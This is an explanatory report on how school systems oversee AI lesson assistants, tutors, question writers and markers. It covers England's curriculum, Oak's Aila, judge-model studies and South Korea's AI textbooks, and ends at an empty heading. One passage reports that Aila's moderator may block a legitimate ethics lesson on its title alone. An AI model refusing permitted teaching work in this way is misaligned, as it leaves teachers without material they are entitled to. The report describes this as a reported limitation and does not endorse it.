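# Overseeing AI tutoring and assessment in national school systems: curriculum approval, teacher review and accountability

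## What is being overseen, and by whom?

In most school systems, a ministry writes a national curriculum, which sets out what pupils should learn by subject and age (some countries call it "standards"). Publishers write textbooks to fit it, teachers turn it into lessons, and examiners set tests on it. In the past few years, AI systems have taken over parts of this work. They draft lessons and quizzes, talk pupils through problems, write test questions and mark answers. Oversight here means the arrangements by which someone with authority decides whether this output is fit for pupils, and someone corrects it and answers for it when it is not.

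Nearly all education systems have both a set curriculum and examinations. The *TIMSS 2023 Encyclopedia* (Reynolds, Aldrich and colleagues), a companion to an international study of mathematics and science, counts 60 systems with a national mathematics curriculum for the fourth grade, roughly age ten, and 61 with examinations that have consequences for individual pupils, such as entry to a university. Systems differ much more in who checks the steps between the curriculum and the examination.

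### Fractions at age ten

In England a ten-year-old is in Year 5 or Year 6. The UK government's *National curriculum in England* has Year 5 pupils learn to add fractions whose denominators are the same or are "multiples of the same number", such as 2/3 + 1/6. Sums like 1/2 + 1/3, for which the pupil has to find a new denominator, come in Year 6. Read literally, the wording also puts 1/4 + 1/6 in Year 5, because 4 and 6 are both multiples of 2, but many teachers would probably leave that sum until Year 6. Schools must cover the content by the end of the key stage, a block of years that here runs from Year 3 to Year 6, but may teach any of it earlier or later than the document sets out.

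The curriculum does not bind every school, and it is also changing. Roberts (2025) explains in *The school curriculum in England*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that academies (state-funded schools outside local-authority control) did not then have to follow it, although a bill before Parliament would require them to. The government plans to publish a revised curriculum in 2027 for teaching from 2028. The review that preceded this plan recommended a new order for mathematics content up to age 14, so anyone who has matched a product to the current order will have to match it again.

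England has no general system of textbook approval. In 2014 Tim Oates, who had led a review of the curriculum, suggested state approval on the model of Hong Kong and Singapore, as the teachers' magazine Tes reported in *Turn the page on 'anti-textbook ethos', report urges*. The closest England came was a 2016 grant scheme that let primary schools buy mathematics textbooks from a short government-approved list. For older pupils, the awarding organisations, which set and mark qualifications, fill part of the gap. One of them, AQA, explains in *Approved textbooks* that its subject experts check certain books against its specifications, and that schools need not buy them. Many younger pupils have no textbook. Lenon (2021), in *Why are English schools not using textbooks?*, put the share of ten-year-olds with a school-issued textbook at 10% in England and 99% in South Korea. The figures are old,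 but the lack of textbooks explains why worksheets, which a publisher's editor may never have read, matter so much in English classrooms.

Singapore uses prior approval, which means an authority must approve textbooks before schools use them. Commercial publishers write books to a new syllabus and the Ministry of Education reviews them against it, according to TIMSS & PIRLS's *Instruction for Mathematics and Science in Primary and Lower Secondary Grades*. Schools then choose from the ministry's *Approved textbook list*, which it updates every August. An approved book carries the ministry's stamp, and anyone who copies the stamp without permission risks prosecution.

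Teachers are responsible for their lessons and quizzes. English schools may organise their teaching as they see fit, so the only people who check a quiz on fractions are the teacher who wrote it, perhaps a colleague, and the pupils who take it. Pupils will probably be the ones to point out a question that has no right answer.

The official test at the end of Year 6 is another matter. An outside body sets and marks it, and the government publishes the results school by school, as Isaacs, Golding and Richardson (2024), in *England*, describe. That body is the Standards and Testing Agency, part of the education ministry, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, supervises its work. According to the Standards and Testing Agency's *Test development handbook 2024*, a question takes two to three years to reach a live paper:

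- A specialist drafts the question, and about 60 pupils in at least two schools try it.
- Three panels read it: practising teachers, a group of subject specialists and markers, and experts in special needs and in teaching English as an additional language.
- About 300 pupils try the amended version, and the panels read it again.
- About 1,000 pupils then sit it in a pre-test, which gives the agency statistics on its difficulty.

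The reviewers look for wording that pupils misread, because the mark would then measure reading rather than fractions. In multiple-choice questions, they check that the wrong options are plausible and actually wrong. For 2/3 + 1/6, a good wrong option would be 3/9, the result of adding the numerators and denominators separately. Plain arithmetic questions can skip the early trials, but every question in a live test has gone through at least one pre-test. The agency was still trialling new questions in schools in 2026, as NFER's *2026 item validation trial of key stage 2 test materials* confirms for reading.

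Before AI, only one adult might have read a quiz question, while three panels reviewed a word problem in the official test twice and about 1,360 pupils tried it out. This division of effort was sensible, but it depended on questions being slow to write.

### Where AI enters

AI now appears at four points along this path. Teachers use lesson assistants to draft lessons, worksheets or quizzes before pupils see them. AI tutors talk directly with pupils, explaining material, asking questions and giving practice. The UK government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (January 2026) promises such tools to English schools by the end of 2027. AI question writers draft items for tests or for the question banks that examiners use to build tests. AI markers score pupils' answers or comment on them.

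Adam and Lester (2026), in *How Is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, class lesson planning and marking as "upgrades" to work that teachers already do, and tutor chatbots as a disruption of the teacher's role. This distinction is useful for oversight because a teacher can review a lesson assistant's output before it reaches the class, whereas a pupil reads a tutor chatbot's output before any teacher does. Real products don't always fit one category, though. As Adam and Lester note, practice platforms that choose exercises for each pupil now often include a chatbot, and the same window may also show a score.

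All four uses now usually rely on a large language model. The model computes a probability for every word or part of a word that could come next in the text. The software picks one in line with those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts a vast body of text well, then train it further on examples and graded answers so that it follows instructions. Answers vary because the pick usually involves chance, and because the pupil's wording, the earlier conversation, the supplier's hidden instructions and the version of the model all change the probabilities. Answers can be fluent but wrong because training favours text that is likely or that graders liked, and the basic procedure does not check each statement against the facts, though suppliers can add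 such checks. Many suppliers also use retrieval, in which the software looks up passages in a chosen library, such as a ministry's own lesson materials, and gives them to the model to base its answer on. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them.

The leading models of 2026 will seldom get a fraction sum for ten-year-olds wrong. They are more likely to explain it in a way that doesn't suit the class or the pupil. An AI tutor might turn 2/3 + 1/6 into 12/18 + 3/18, correctly getting 15/18, when the pupil has only learned to change thirds into sixths. It might also misjudge why a pupil wrote 3/9 and clearly explain a mistake the pupil didn't make.

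### Fixed and generated material

Overseeing AI in schools is difficult mostly because an authority cannot read in advance what a particular child will read. A textbook page is the same for every pupil, so a reviewer can check it before any child sees it, and the publisher can issue one correction for all copies if it contains a mistake. An AI tutor writes its reply only when a pupil asks. Two children may get different explanations of the same sum, and both may get something else next month, after the supplier has changed the model. An authority can still examine the tutor's library, its instructions and its behaviour on a sample of questions.

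The boundary is not simply between AI and non-AI material, because some AI output is fixed before pupils see it. A worksheet from a lesson assistant does not change once it is generated, so a teacher can read it like any other worksheet before photocopying it. A product's name does not show whether all its content is fixed, since South Korea's AI textbooks combined fixed pages with functions that responded to the pupil.

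The Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body, tries to turn the distinction into rules in its *Sovereign Education-AI Reference Architecture* (2026), a template for ministries in poorer and smaller countries. The template has three levels of control. A person must approve anything meant for learners before its release. Drafts for teachers' own use go straight to the teacher, marked as not ready for learners, and reviewers check a sample afterwards. Formatting and administrative templates need only be logged. The last two levels are lighter because a country cannot train 50,000 teachers to review all AI output, even if a pilot can train 50.

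This seems workable for worksheets. But if the strictest level were applied literally to a tutor, each reply would have to wait for a teacher, and students could not hold a conversation with it. A ministry that wants live tutors has to approve something other than individual replies.

### What hangs on the result

How much checking is justified depends on the use. Formative assessment, such as the Thursday quiz, guides teaching and has no formal consequence for the pupil. High-stakes assessment affects a pupil's qualification or progression, or a school's standing. England's Year 6 tests are high-stakes chiefly because they affect the school; the first use the Standards and Testing Agency lists for the results is holding schools to account. GCSE examinations, taken at 16, have consequences for the pupils themselves. Isaacs and colleagues point out that those who miss grade 4 in English or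 mathematics must continue studying the subject.

If an AI marker wrongly rejects 10/12 as an answer to 2/3 + 1/6 on a quiz, the teacher may waste ten minutes reteaching something the pupil knows. In an examination, the same error loses the pupil a mark and possibly a grade, and it affects every pupil who left the fraction unsimplified. Both cases concern validity, which is how far the evidence supports reading a mark as a measure of what the test is meant to measure, but an examination needs far more evidence.

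The way schools use these tools also changes over time. A practice score first meant as a hint to the teacher becomes high-stakes once a school uses it to decide who moves up a year. The Commonwealth of Learning excludes automated decisions on progression and certification from its template, and applies the strictest control to assessment items and marking guidance, whatever their purpose.

### The five parties

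Five parties share the work of oversight, and none of them sees the whole. The fifth, the supplier, is the company or public body that provides the product to schools. Practice varies by country and contract, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | The curriculum, national results, and whatever suppliers disclose for approval or under contract | The curriculum, approval lists where they exist, funding and purchasing conditions |
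| Exam regulator or awarding organisation | Test questions, mark schemes and marked work; very little of ordinary lessons | The rules of official tests, the questions, the marking |
| School | Which tools it has bought, and any usage reports that come with them | The choice of tool, its settings, who may use it, the local order of teaching |
| Teacher | Drafts before use, pupils' work, sometimes a record of their chats | Any draft or lesson, and whether the class uses the tool at all |
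| Supplier | Instructions, library, test results and, where the law and contract allow, logs of use | The behaviour of the product, for every school at once |

The teacher knows the child but has almost no control over the model. The supplier can change the product overnight for thousands of classes it has never seen. The supplier often lacks full control too, since it may rent its model from a larger AI company and learn of changes only when that company announces them.

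Contracts are the main way to narrow these gaps. For systems that use outside computing services, the Commonwealth of Learning proposes minimum terms that include disclosure of subcontractors and a right for education authorities to audit and independently evaluate the system. It also calls for tamper-evident logs and a record of each version of the library and of the model's settings. Without such terms, a ministry would have trouble finding out why a tutor's explanations of fractions had become worse from one month to the next.

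All this assumes that someone in authority chose the tool, but often no one did. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook* (2026) describes generative AI as mostly freely accessible and "largely used beyond institutional control". In TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, 37% of lower secondary teachers had used AI for their job in 2024, and the share is very likely higher now. Fifty-seven percent agreed that AI helps to write or improve lesson plans.

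The newest large source on pupils is PISA 2025, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, which more than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took, according to *International launch of PISA 2025* (Cormann, 2026). Pupils who did not use AI for tasks such as summarising, drafting or research scored on average about 20 points higher in science than those who did. *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* equates this gap with about a year of schooling. Frequency also seems to matter. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reports that pupils who use AI once or twice a week perform much like non-users. These are comparisons between different pupils, and those who struggle may simply turn to AI more.

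## How is AI-generated material matched to a national curriculum?

A supplier that describes a tool as "aligned with the national curriculum" may mean only that it covers the right topics. Full alignment also requires a match in level of difficulty, place in the teaching order, and the type of thinking the pupil has to do. A quiz can match the curriculum in one of these respects but not another, and a technique that keeps a model on topic may do little to improve the other three.

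### A fractions quiz on four levels

Suppose a Year 5 teacher in England asks a lesson assistant for a quiz on adding fractions. The class can already rewrite one fraction to match the other's denominator, as in 2/3 + 1/6 = 4/6 + 1/6. By the end of the week, pupils should be able to do such sums and explain why the denominators have to match. The assistant drafts four questions:

| Draft question | Topic | Difficulty | Teaching order | Type of thinking |
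|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is 3/4 of 20? | Fails: nothing to add | Passes | Passes | Calculation only |
| 7/16 + 5/96 | Passes | Fails: awkward numbers | Passes | Calculation only |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | Passes | Passes | Fails: a Year 6 method | Calculation only |
| 2/3 + 1/6 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Calculation only |

A keyword search for "fractions, Year 5" would accept the first question, although it tests a different skill. The second fits the Year 5 wording because 96 is a multiple of 16, and it needs only the method the class knows. But a ten-year-old has to notice that 16 goes into 96 six times, so a wrong answer may come from not knowing the multiplication tables well. 1/2 + 1/3 looks easier because the numbers are small, but it needs the Year 6 method.

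Only 2/3 + 1/6 passes the first three checks, and a quiz made up entirely of such sums would still miss half of the teacher's aim, since none of them asks for an explanation. Educators often sort tasks by Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of six kinds of thinking that runs from remembering and understanding through applying and analysing to evaluating and creating. A better last question would be: "A pupil writes 2/3 + 1/6 = 3/9. How can you tell that this is wrong without working out the right answer?" (3/9 is the same as 1/3, and adding something to 2/3 cannot make it smaller.)

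Teaching order is the hardest of the four to check from outside the school. English schools may reorder content within a key stage, so the question 1/2 + 1/3 could suit a Year 5 class that is ahead of the national curriculum. A tool that has only the national curriculum would reject the question, and would need the school's own plan to accept it.

### Chatbots without special instructions

A general chatbot will write a lesson plan without referring to any curriculum. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) tested how closely such plans match official standards when the prompts do not mention them. Five models (Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each planned a 60-minute physics lesson on the electromagnetic spectrum from three differently organised prompts, producing 15 plans in total.

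A program then converted each learning objective, and each of the relevant US science standards, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compared the lists by cosine similarity, on which 1 would mean identical meaning. Liu counts anything below 0.20 as weak. All five averages fell below that, from 0.06 for DeepSeek and Gemini to 0.11 for Claude, although Liu calls the result "moderate" in the discussion. The objectives also required only modest thinking. On Bloom's six levels, numbered from 1 to 6, they averaged between 1.6 (Gemini) and 2.3 (GPT-5), so most had pupils list, identify or explain things.

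It would be unwise to rely on the similarity scores, because a short objective such as "list the bands of the spectrum" can be a sensible step towards a long, abstract standard and still score low against it. All three of Claude's plans cited the standards by code, yet their average similarity score was 0.11. Either the plans cited standards they didn't address or the measure misses real alignment, and only a physics teacher reading the plans could tell which. The study also covers only one topic, and it dates the plans to June 2025, before some of the models it names were released.

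Older studies that Liu reviews reached similar conclusions. Baytak (2024) examined 18 seventh-grade plans from ChatGPT and Google Gemini and found their objectives narrower than New Jersey's standards. Dornburg and Davin found that the activities within ChatGPT's language lessons did not build up in difficulty. On the fourth level, *Civic Education in the Age of AI* advises teachers to revise AI-made civics plans to call for more critical and creative work. Much of this no longer describes what models can do, but models still have to guess which curriculum applies when nobody tells them, which is the underlying cause of these problems.

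### Prompts, libraries and further training

The easiest remedy is for the supplier or a careful teacher to put the year group, the exact objectives and a list of exclusions in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. For the fractions quiz, the instruction "one denominator must be a multiple of the other, and neither may exceed 12" would probably have prevented both 7/16 + 5/96 and 1/2 + 1/3. Instructions make suitable output more likely but do not guarantee it, and they are only as good as the text someone pasted in. If the prompt names a curriculum without quoting it, the model relies on its training data, which may reflect an old version or another country's curriculum.

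Retrieval gives the model approved material to work from. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The supplier splits the approved lessons into passages and labels each with its subject and year.
2. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a teacher asks for a lesson, the software converts the request in the same way and picks out the closest passages.
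4. It adds these passages to the prompt and instructs the model to base its answer on them.

Clark, Dowland and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Evaluation*, cite a UK government trial in which access to a good library raised accuracy from 67% to 92%. They work at Oak National Academy, a public body that makes lesson materials for English schools. Their own tool uses a stricter variant called content anchoring, in which the model must stay within one existing lesson.

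With retrieval, a supplier can guarantee which library the software searches and keep a record of the passages it found, but it cannot guarantee that the model will stick to them or that the closest passage is the right one. Year 5 and Year 6 lessons on adding fractions use nearly the same words, so a search by meaning alone could easily return a lesson for the wrong year. The labels prevent this if they are accurate and the software filters by them. Some developers combine the library with firm instructions. In Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues' *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), a prototype for teacher-training colleges, hidden prompts set the curriculum boundaries and limit what the software may look up.

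Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on chosen examples, such as national textbooks and past examination papers. In *ConnectED*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for Vietnam with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that a school system could afford to run. Their examples came from official textbooks, examination materials and about 700 Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, and included unsafe requests paired with suitable refusals. They also trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, which a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, had ranked for correctness, clarity and tone. This raises the probability of the higher-ranked answer relative to the lower-ranked one.

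The tuned model correctly answered 87.0% of 3,119 questions from Vietnam's 2025 school-leaving examination, up from 80.9%. Gemini 3 Pro got 92.5% without this training. A ministry that can afford a large commercial model may therefore gain no accuracy by fine-tuning a small one, though doing so could still be worthwhile for cost or control. Doan and colleagues cannot rule out that some examination questions were in the training data. The examination also tests whether a model can answer end-of-school questions, which is a different skill from writing a lesson that fits the curriculum for a given week and school year.

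Fine-tuning also makes errors harder to trace. A supplier that uses retrieval can look up the passage behind a faulty worksheet and correct it. After fine-tuning, the influence of any one textbook page is spread over billions of numbers in the model, and a change in the curriculum may require more training.

### Codes and links between objectives

These methods all treat the curriculum as ordinary text. A machine-readable curriculum stores each objective as a separate record with its own code, subject, year and links to related objectives. "Find equivalent fractions" might link to "add fractions when one denominator is a multiple of the other", which in turn links to "find a common denominator and add". Software could follow the links backwards from a draft question and warn the teacher if the class has not reached one of the earlier objectives. This helps teachers check the teaching order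 more directly than the other methods do.

England is building a fully digitised curriculum. According to the UK government's *AI Classroom Tutors*, it will help teachers to "make links within and across subjects" and let educational tools connect to it directly. An early prototype, the Department for Education's *The draft national curriculum in England* (2026), went online on 30 November 2026. Oak helped to build it, and some planned features are still missing. The department's *Mathematics* pages let readers browse the draft by year, or by strand to follow how a topic develops. The consultation, the department's *Education for all* (2026), runs until 7 February 2027.

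If curriculum objectives are coded, a program can establish with certainty that one comes before another in the official sequence. Someone still has to decide which objective a new question belongs to, and if a language model does the labelling, the labels can be wrong. Codes also don't clarify vague wording, such as "multiples of the same number" in the present Year 5 objective. A program that took this phrase literally would accept 1/2 + 1/3, because the denominators 2 and 3 are both multiples of 1, so people who write a curriculum for machines will have to specify which pairs of denominators they mean.

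One of the mathematics draft's writers argues in Tes' *We focused on depth for the new maths curriculum* (2026) that the changes will give pupils more time to master the fundamentals. If that means moving content between years, a worksheet in an existing library could still be correct but labelled for the wrong year.

### Aila, England's public lesson assistant

Oak National Academy has published more about its lesson assistant, Aila, than most suppliers have about theirs. Oak launched Aila in September 2024 as the first publicly available generative AI tool funded by the UK government. A teacher picks a year group, subject and topic. Aila proposes a learning objective based on the national curriculum, then drafts the lesson section by section, and the teacher can change each part along the way. Oak chose not to build a tool that produces a finished lesson in one click.

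Oak's interim chief executive wrote in Tes' *AI must fit education's needs, not the other way round* (2025) that the library behind Oak's AI tool would reach more than 13,000 lessons that autumn, covering every national curriculum subject. Subject specialists wrote the lessons, and anyone may reuse them under an open licence. He argued that general AI tools draw on an internet that is "more US than UK" in its spelling and cultural references.

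A library also needs clear rights to its material. *Row over claim Oak used copyrighted content to build AI tool* (Kenney, 2026) reports a claim that Oak, without permission, built Aila partly with materials that publishers had supplied during the pandemic. Oak replies that the Publishers Association has not identified any specific material. The dispute was still open in November 2026. A ministry planning its own library would do well to settle in advance whether permission to show a lesson to pupils also covers using it in an AI tool.

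Clark, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools*, describe four safeguards around the model, which was then OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- A long prompt sets out Oak's rules for a good lesson, including what suits each age and subject.
- A screening program examines what the teacher types. If it detects an attempt to manipulate the model, the text never reaches it.
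- A separate AI moderator scores each section of the lesson from 1 to 5 against lists of sensitive and harmful content. Anything below 5 on a sensitive topic brings up a warning for the teacher. Anything below 5 on a harmful one blocks the lesson and ends the session.
- The teacher reviews the material before it reaches pupils.

The moderator is not given Aila's instructions or the teacher's request, so neither can affect its decisions. Oak tuned it on lessons that Oak's specialists had labelled for sensitive content, then tested it on some of the 45,000 lessons that teachers had made since the launch and more than 1,000 that Oak generated for the purpose. The moderator is cautious, and might reject a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" on its title alone, even though the finished lesson could be a suitable religious studies lesson for 15-year-olds on the ethics of such weapons.

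This automatic screening does not check curriculum alignment. A harmless lesson on 1/2 + 1/3 would pass both the input screen and the moderator whether it was meant for Year 5 or Year 2. Alignment depends on the prompt, the library and the teacher, who can strengthen or weaken it. Clark and colleagues point out that lessons Aila writes with no teacher input are the most age-appropriate it can produce, and that a teacher's requests can steer a lesson away from the curriculum. Teachers sometimes do this deliberately, since schools also teach things that the curriculum leaves out, such as outdoor skills.

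The largest trial of Aila measured workload. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* covers 464 teachers of pupils aged seven to 11 in 108 schools in autumn 2025. Some, chosen at random, were encouraged to use Aila, while the others were told not to but could use other AI tools. The Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on planning, compared with three hours and 19 minutes in the other group. Some teachers praised Aila's fit with the curriculum, especially for unfamiliar topics, while others preferred to adapt plans they already had. Use of Aila fell over the ten weeks. NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila* (2026) also evaluates workload, so the time saved does not show that the lessons were well aligned with the curriculum.

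### Using a model to judge lessons

Oak's staff cannot read tens of thousands of lessons, so they built a second AI tool to grade them, a technique they call auto-evaluation. To study it, Clark and colleagues collected 4,985 lessons for ages five to 16 in five subjects. Teachers made 2,249 of them with Aila, and Aila produced the other 2,736 alone. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored every lesson on 24 criteria and gave a reason for each score. It rated 19 of the criteria from 1 to 5 and marked the other five true or false.

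Quizzes repeatedly scored below average on whether the wrong options in multiple-choice questions were close enough to the right answer to make pupils think. Oak asked 20 of its own qualified teachers to score a sample on the same scale, to find out whether the low scores were due to the quizzes or the judge. After the team dropped one teacher's scores as unreliable, 311 questions remained, each scored by a single teacher.

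The judge was much too strict. It matched the teacher's score on 19% of the questions and gave a lower one on 75%. The teachers' reasons were more useful than their scores. Clark, Henkel and colleagues give examples in *Improving Quality and Safety in AI-Generated Lessons*. One weak question asked what the Atacama Desert is known for and offered "being one of the driest places on Earth" alongside a rainforest, snowy mountains and tropical beaches. Pupils could pick out the right answer from its grammar alone. A strong question asked for the name of the outer edge of a circle and offered circumference, radius, diameter and segment, all parts of a circle that pupils mix up.

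Oak added these findings and sample questions to the judge's instructions and ran it again. Exact agreement with the teachers rose to 27%, and agreement to within one point rose from 50% to 61%. The team also used quadratic weighted kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger disagreements carry much more weight, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one. Kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.32, but the judge was still far from matching the teachers.

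Even that gain may be overstated, because the team apparently tested the new instructions on the same questions it had used to develop the guidance. With only one teacher per question, we also can't tell how often two teachers would have agreed, and so how high the judge could reasonably have scored.

After the revision, the judge gave the lowest score to 78% of the questions that teachers had scored lowest, but teachers agreed with only 22% of its lowest scores. Clark and colleagues prefer a judge that is too strict to one that is too lenient because it is more likely to reveal problems. That makes sense while Oak's staff use the scores to compare versions of Aila before release. If the same scores appeared as warnings on a teacher's screen, most would be false alarms, and teachers would probably learn to ignore them.

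Clark, Dowland and colleagues report in *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?* that Oak also added the findings to Aila's main prompt and that the quizzes got better, but they give no figures for the improvement. Oak planned to add an "improvement agent" that would use the judge's comments to revise a lesson before the teacher sees it.

None of the 24 criteria compares a lesson with the text of the national curriculum, and this gap matters more for alignment than the kappa does. Most criteria compare parts of a lesson with each other, for example by checking whether the final quiz tests the lesson's own key points or whether the tasks get harder. One criterion covers whether the level suits the pupils' age, but the judge receives the key stage rather than the year, and Years 3 to 6 share a key stage. It therefore cannot reliably detect that 1/2 + 1/3 comes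 too early for a Year 5 class. A coherent, accurate and well-paced lesson could earn high marks throughout even if its content belonged to another year.

*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge science lessons as trained reviewers do, using EQuIP, an American rubric for checking materials against the national science standards. Published EQuIP reviews rate whole units, so two researchers went through them and worked out which rating and evidence applied to each lesson on 13 criteria. A score of 3 is the best, 1 is inadequate, and 0 means that the lesson offers no evidence either way. The resulting benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with scoring rules, contains 273 lessons and 3,549 scores.

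The two researchers hardly agreed at first, with a kappa of 0.23 on 29 trial lessons. They met twice to settle the disputed cases and agree on rules, then scored the same lessons again and reached 0.72. Human experts need training before their judgements agree, which is a reason not to treat one teacher's score as the truth, in Oak's study or elsewhere.

The models performed poorly, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.06 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.16 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the best model without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the benchmark's training lessons, with extra examples of the rarer scores, raised its kappa to 0.26. A ministry that compared models only by how many scores they got exactly right might pick the worst one. A related model got 54% exactly right, more than any other, but its kappa was zero, apparently because it gave almost everything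 the most common score.

Li and colleagues also asked each model to quote its evidence with page numbers. In one example they discuss, two versions of Qwen gave the right score and relevant quotations but cited the wrong pages, so a teacher checking them would have had to search the document.

These were small models, already dated in 2026, and the lessons averaged nearly 6,000 words. The current leading models process long documents much better and would very likely score higher. The choice of lessons is harder to fix. They came from respected publishers, and only 135 of the 3,549 scores were "inadequate", so even a model that did well on SciEval would have had few chances to identify a bad lesson, which is the main task a ministry would want it for.

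### Approval between drafting stages

If neither the generating model nor the judging model can guarantee alignment, the timing of the teacher's check becomes important. Doan and colleagues built ConnectED around this idea. A directive from Vietnam's education ministry prescribes the form of a lesson plan. Its objectives must cover knowledge, competencies and personal qualities, and its activities must follow four set steps. ConnectED writes these requirements into its prompts and divides the work into stages:

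1. The model extracts the key concepts from the textbook and drafts the objectives. The teacher approves or changes them.
2. It drafts an outline of activities with times, which the teacher can revise or reorder.
3. It turns the approved outline into a full plan with slides, diagrams and animations, again for review.
4. After the lesson, it suggests revisions based on pupils' answers to quizzes, and the teacher decides which to accept.

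This arrangement lets teachers correct an early error with little work. In the fractions example, the teacher would see the objective "add fractions with different denominators" as a single line at the first stage and could narrow it immediately. With a tool that delivers everything at once, the teacher might not notice the same error until the seventh question of a worksheet, after the tool had built the slides and examples around it.

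The evidence for this is thin but encouraging. Eighteen teachers rated the full system 4.7 out of 5, against 3.9 for a version without teacher review and 3.8 for one without the automatic check of curriculum compliance. Teacher review added little time. Producing a lesson took 30 to 45 minutes with it and 25 to 35 without. When teachers used the same model with ordinary prompts and no stages, a lesson took 90 to 120 minutes and the rating fell to 3.6. These times are rough at best, since Doan and colleagues report 15 to 20 minutes for the full system elsewhere in the paper.

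These ratings measure teachers' satisfaction. Testing alignment would require independent reviewers to compare lessons from each version with the ministry's requirements, without knowing which version produced each lesson. Doan and colleagues also did not measure what pupils learned, and they list a controlled study of learning as future work.

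## How have national systems tried to control AI teaching tools?

Education ministries are responsible for every class but never see most lessons, so they need controls that cover more than one teacher's class. Some governments control content by approving products before schools may use them. Others build their own tools and run them on a state platform. Governments can also restrict pupils' access by age, or choose a supplier and set conditions in the contract. Most countries combine these methods. England, where schools choose their own products, relies mainly on published product standards and trials.

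South Korea focused most on controlling content. It extended its textbook law to AI software and authorised products from about a dozen publishers, which were in classrooms by March 2025. The products lost their legal status as textbooks that August.

### Textbook authorisation

South Korean textbooks can reach schools by three routes. The education ministry commissions some books itself. In most main subjects, private publishers write competing books, and a national body authorises those that meet the ministry's criteria. Where the market is too small for either, education authorities can recognise a book through a lighter procedure.

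Authorisation begins with a public notice that lists the subjects, the review criteria and a deadline. Publishers develop their books to fit the notice. Panels of subject specialists and teachers then check each book for accuracy and for coverage of the national curriculum, and publishers make the corrections the panels demand. Each school chooses from the books that pass.

Approval is also commercially valuable. Schools have to use an approved textbook where one exists, and public money pays for it, so a publisher whose book is approved enters a market that the state more or less guarantees. Publishers of other teaching materials have to persuade schools one at a time, and each school has to find the money.

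The government brought AI into this system by changing what counted as a textbook. *From Korea to LAC* (Yi, Park and colleagues, 2026) traces the AI textbooks to the ministry's 2023 Digital Education Innovation Plan. The legal definition came to cover "learning support software using intelligent information technology", which lawmakers later excluded, as Choi (2025) reports in *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*. Ordinary digital tools stayed outside the system. Local education offices buy some of these tools, such as Google Classroom, for schools, according to the OECD.

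An AI textbook combined lesson pages with software that analysed a pupil's work as it came in. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down on AI education*, the plan was to give weaker pupils extra support and stronger ones harder material, and to let teachers adjust their lessons to the results. The government also hoped families would spend less on *hagwon*, the private tutoring institutes that poorer parents cannot afford.

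Specialist panels reviewed the content much as they would for a printed book, and the ministry's technology agency, KERIS, reviewed the software. A panel can read the page that explains 2/3 + 1/6, but reviewers can try only some of the exercise sequences that might follow when a child answers 3/9, because the software chooses the next exercise based on that child's earlier answers. The reviewers also had much less time than usual.

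### A shorter timetable

In January 2025 Kang Kyung-sook, a lawmaker who opposed the programme, put the timetable to the education minister in parliament. The technology magazine Rest of World reports Kang's figures:

| Stage | Printed textbook | AI textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 18 months | 12 months |
| Review | 9 months | 3 months |
| Preparation for schools | 6 months | 3 months |
| Total | 33 months | 18 months |

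Review lost the largest share, two thirds of its usual time, although the reviewers had more to examine than in a printed book.

Publishers could not make full use of even the 12 months they had for development. The Board of Audit and Inspection, the government auditor, found that the ministry issued its technical standards months after inviting publishers to apply, according to The Asia Business Daily. Publishers had to redesign work they had already begun. The auditors also found confusion over whether schools would have to adopt the books.

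The ministry had not prepared the funding well either. Publishers charged for the AI textbooks by subscription, and the ministry estimated that the annual cost would rise from 336.1 billion won in 2025 to 1.07 trillion won in 2028, for a total of about 2.8 trillion won over the four years. It expected the regional education offices to pay out of their general grants. The auditors criticised the ministry for telling the superintendents, the elected heads of these offices, about this plan without consulting them first.

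Opposition had begun well before the launch. A parents' petition, driven mostly by worry about children's use of devices, gathered 56,505 signatures in May and June 2024, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation. In October the superintendents asked the ministry in a letter to slow down, and the minister, Lee Ju-ho, hinted that the subjects planned for 2026 onwards might change (The Asia Business Daily, *Lee Ju-ho "Plan to Prepare AI Digital Textbook Curriculum Adjustment Proposal"*). A month later the ministry dropped Korean language and home economics from the plan and delayed social studies and science to 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Digital Textbooks Excluded from Korean Language and Technology & Home Economics*). The date for English, mathematics and computer science, the first subjects due, did not change.

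Teachers complained mainly about training. The World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) reports that the ministry had set aside $760 million over three years to train them. Yet in a union survey in December 2024, 98.5% of 2,626 teachers called the training on AI textbooks insufficient. The union had sued the minister over the programme a month earlier, so the respondents may not be typical, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so high a figure.

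In January 2025 the government dropped compulsory adoption and called the first year a voluntary trial. By then, publishers had already built their products in the expectation that schools would have to use them.

### One semester in class

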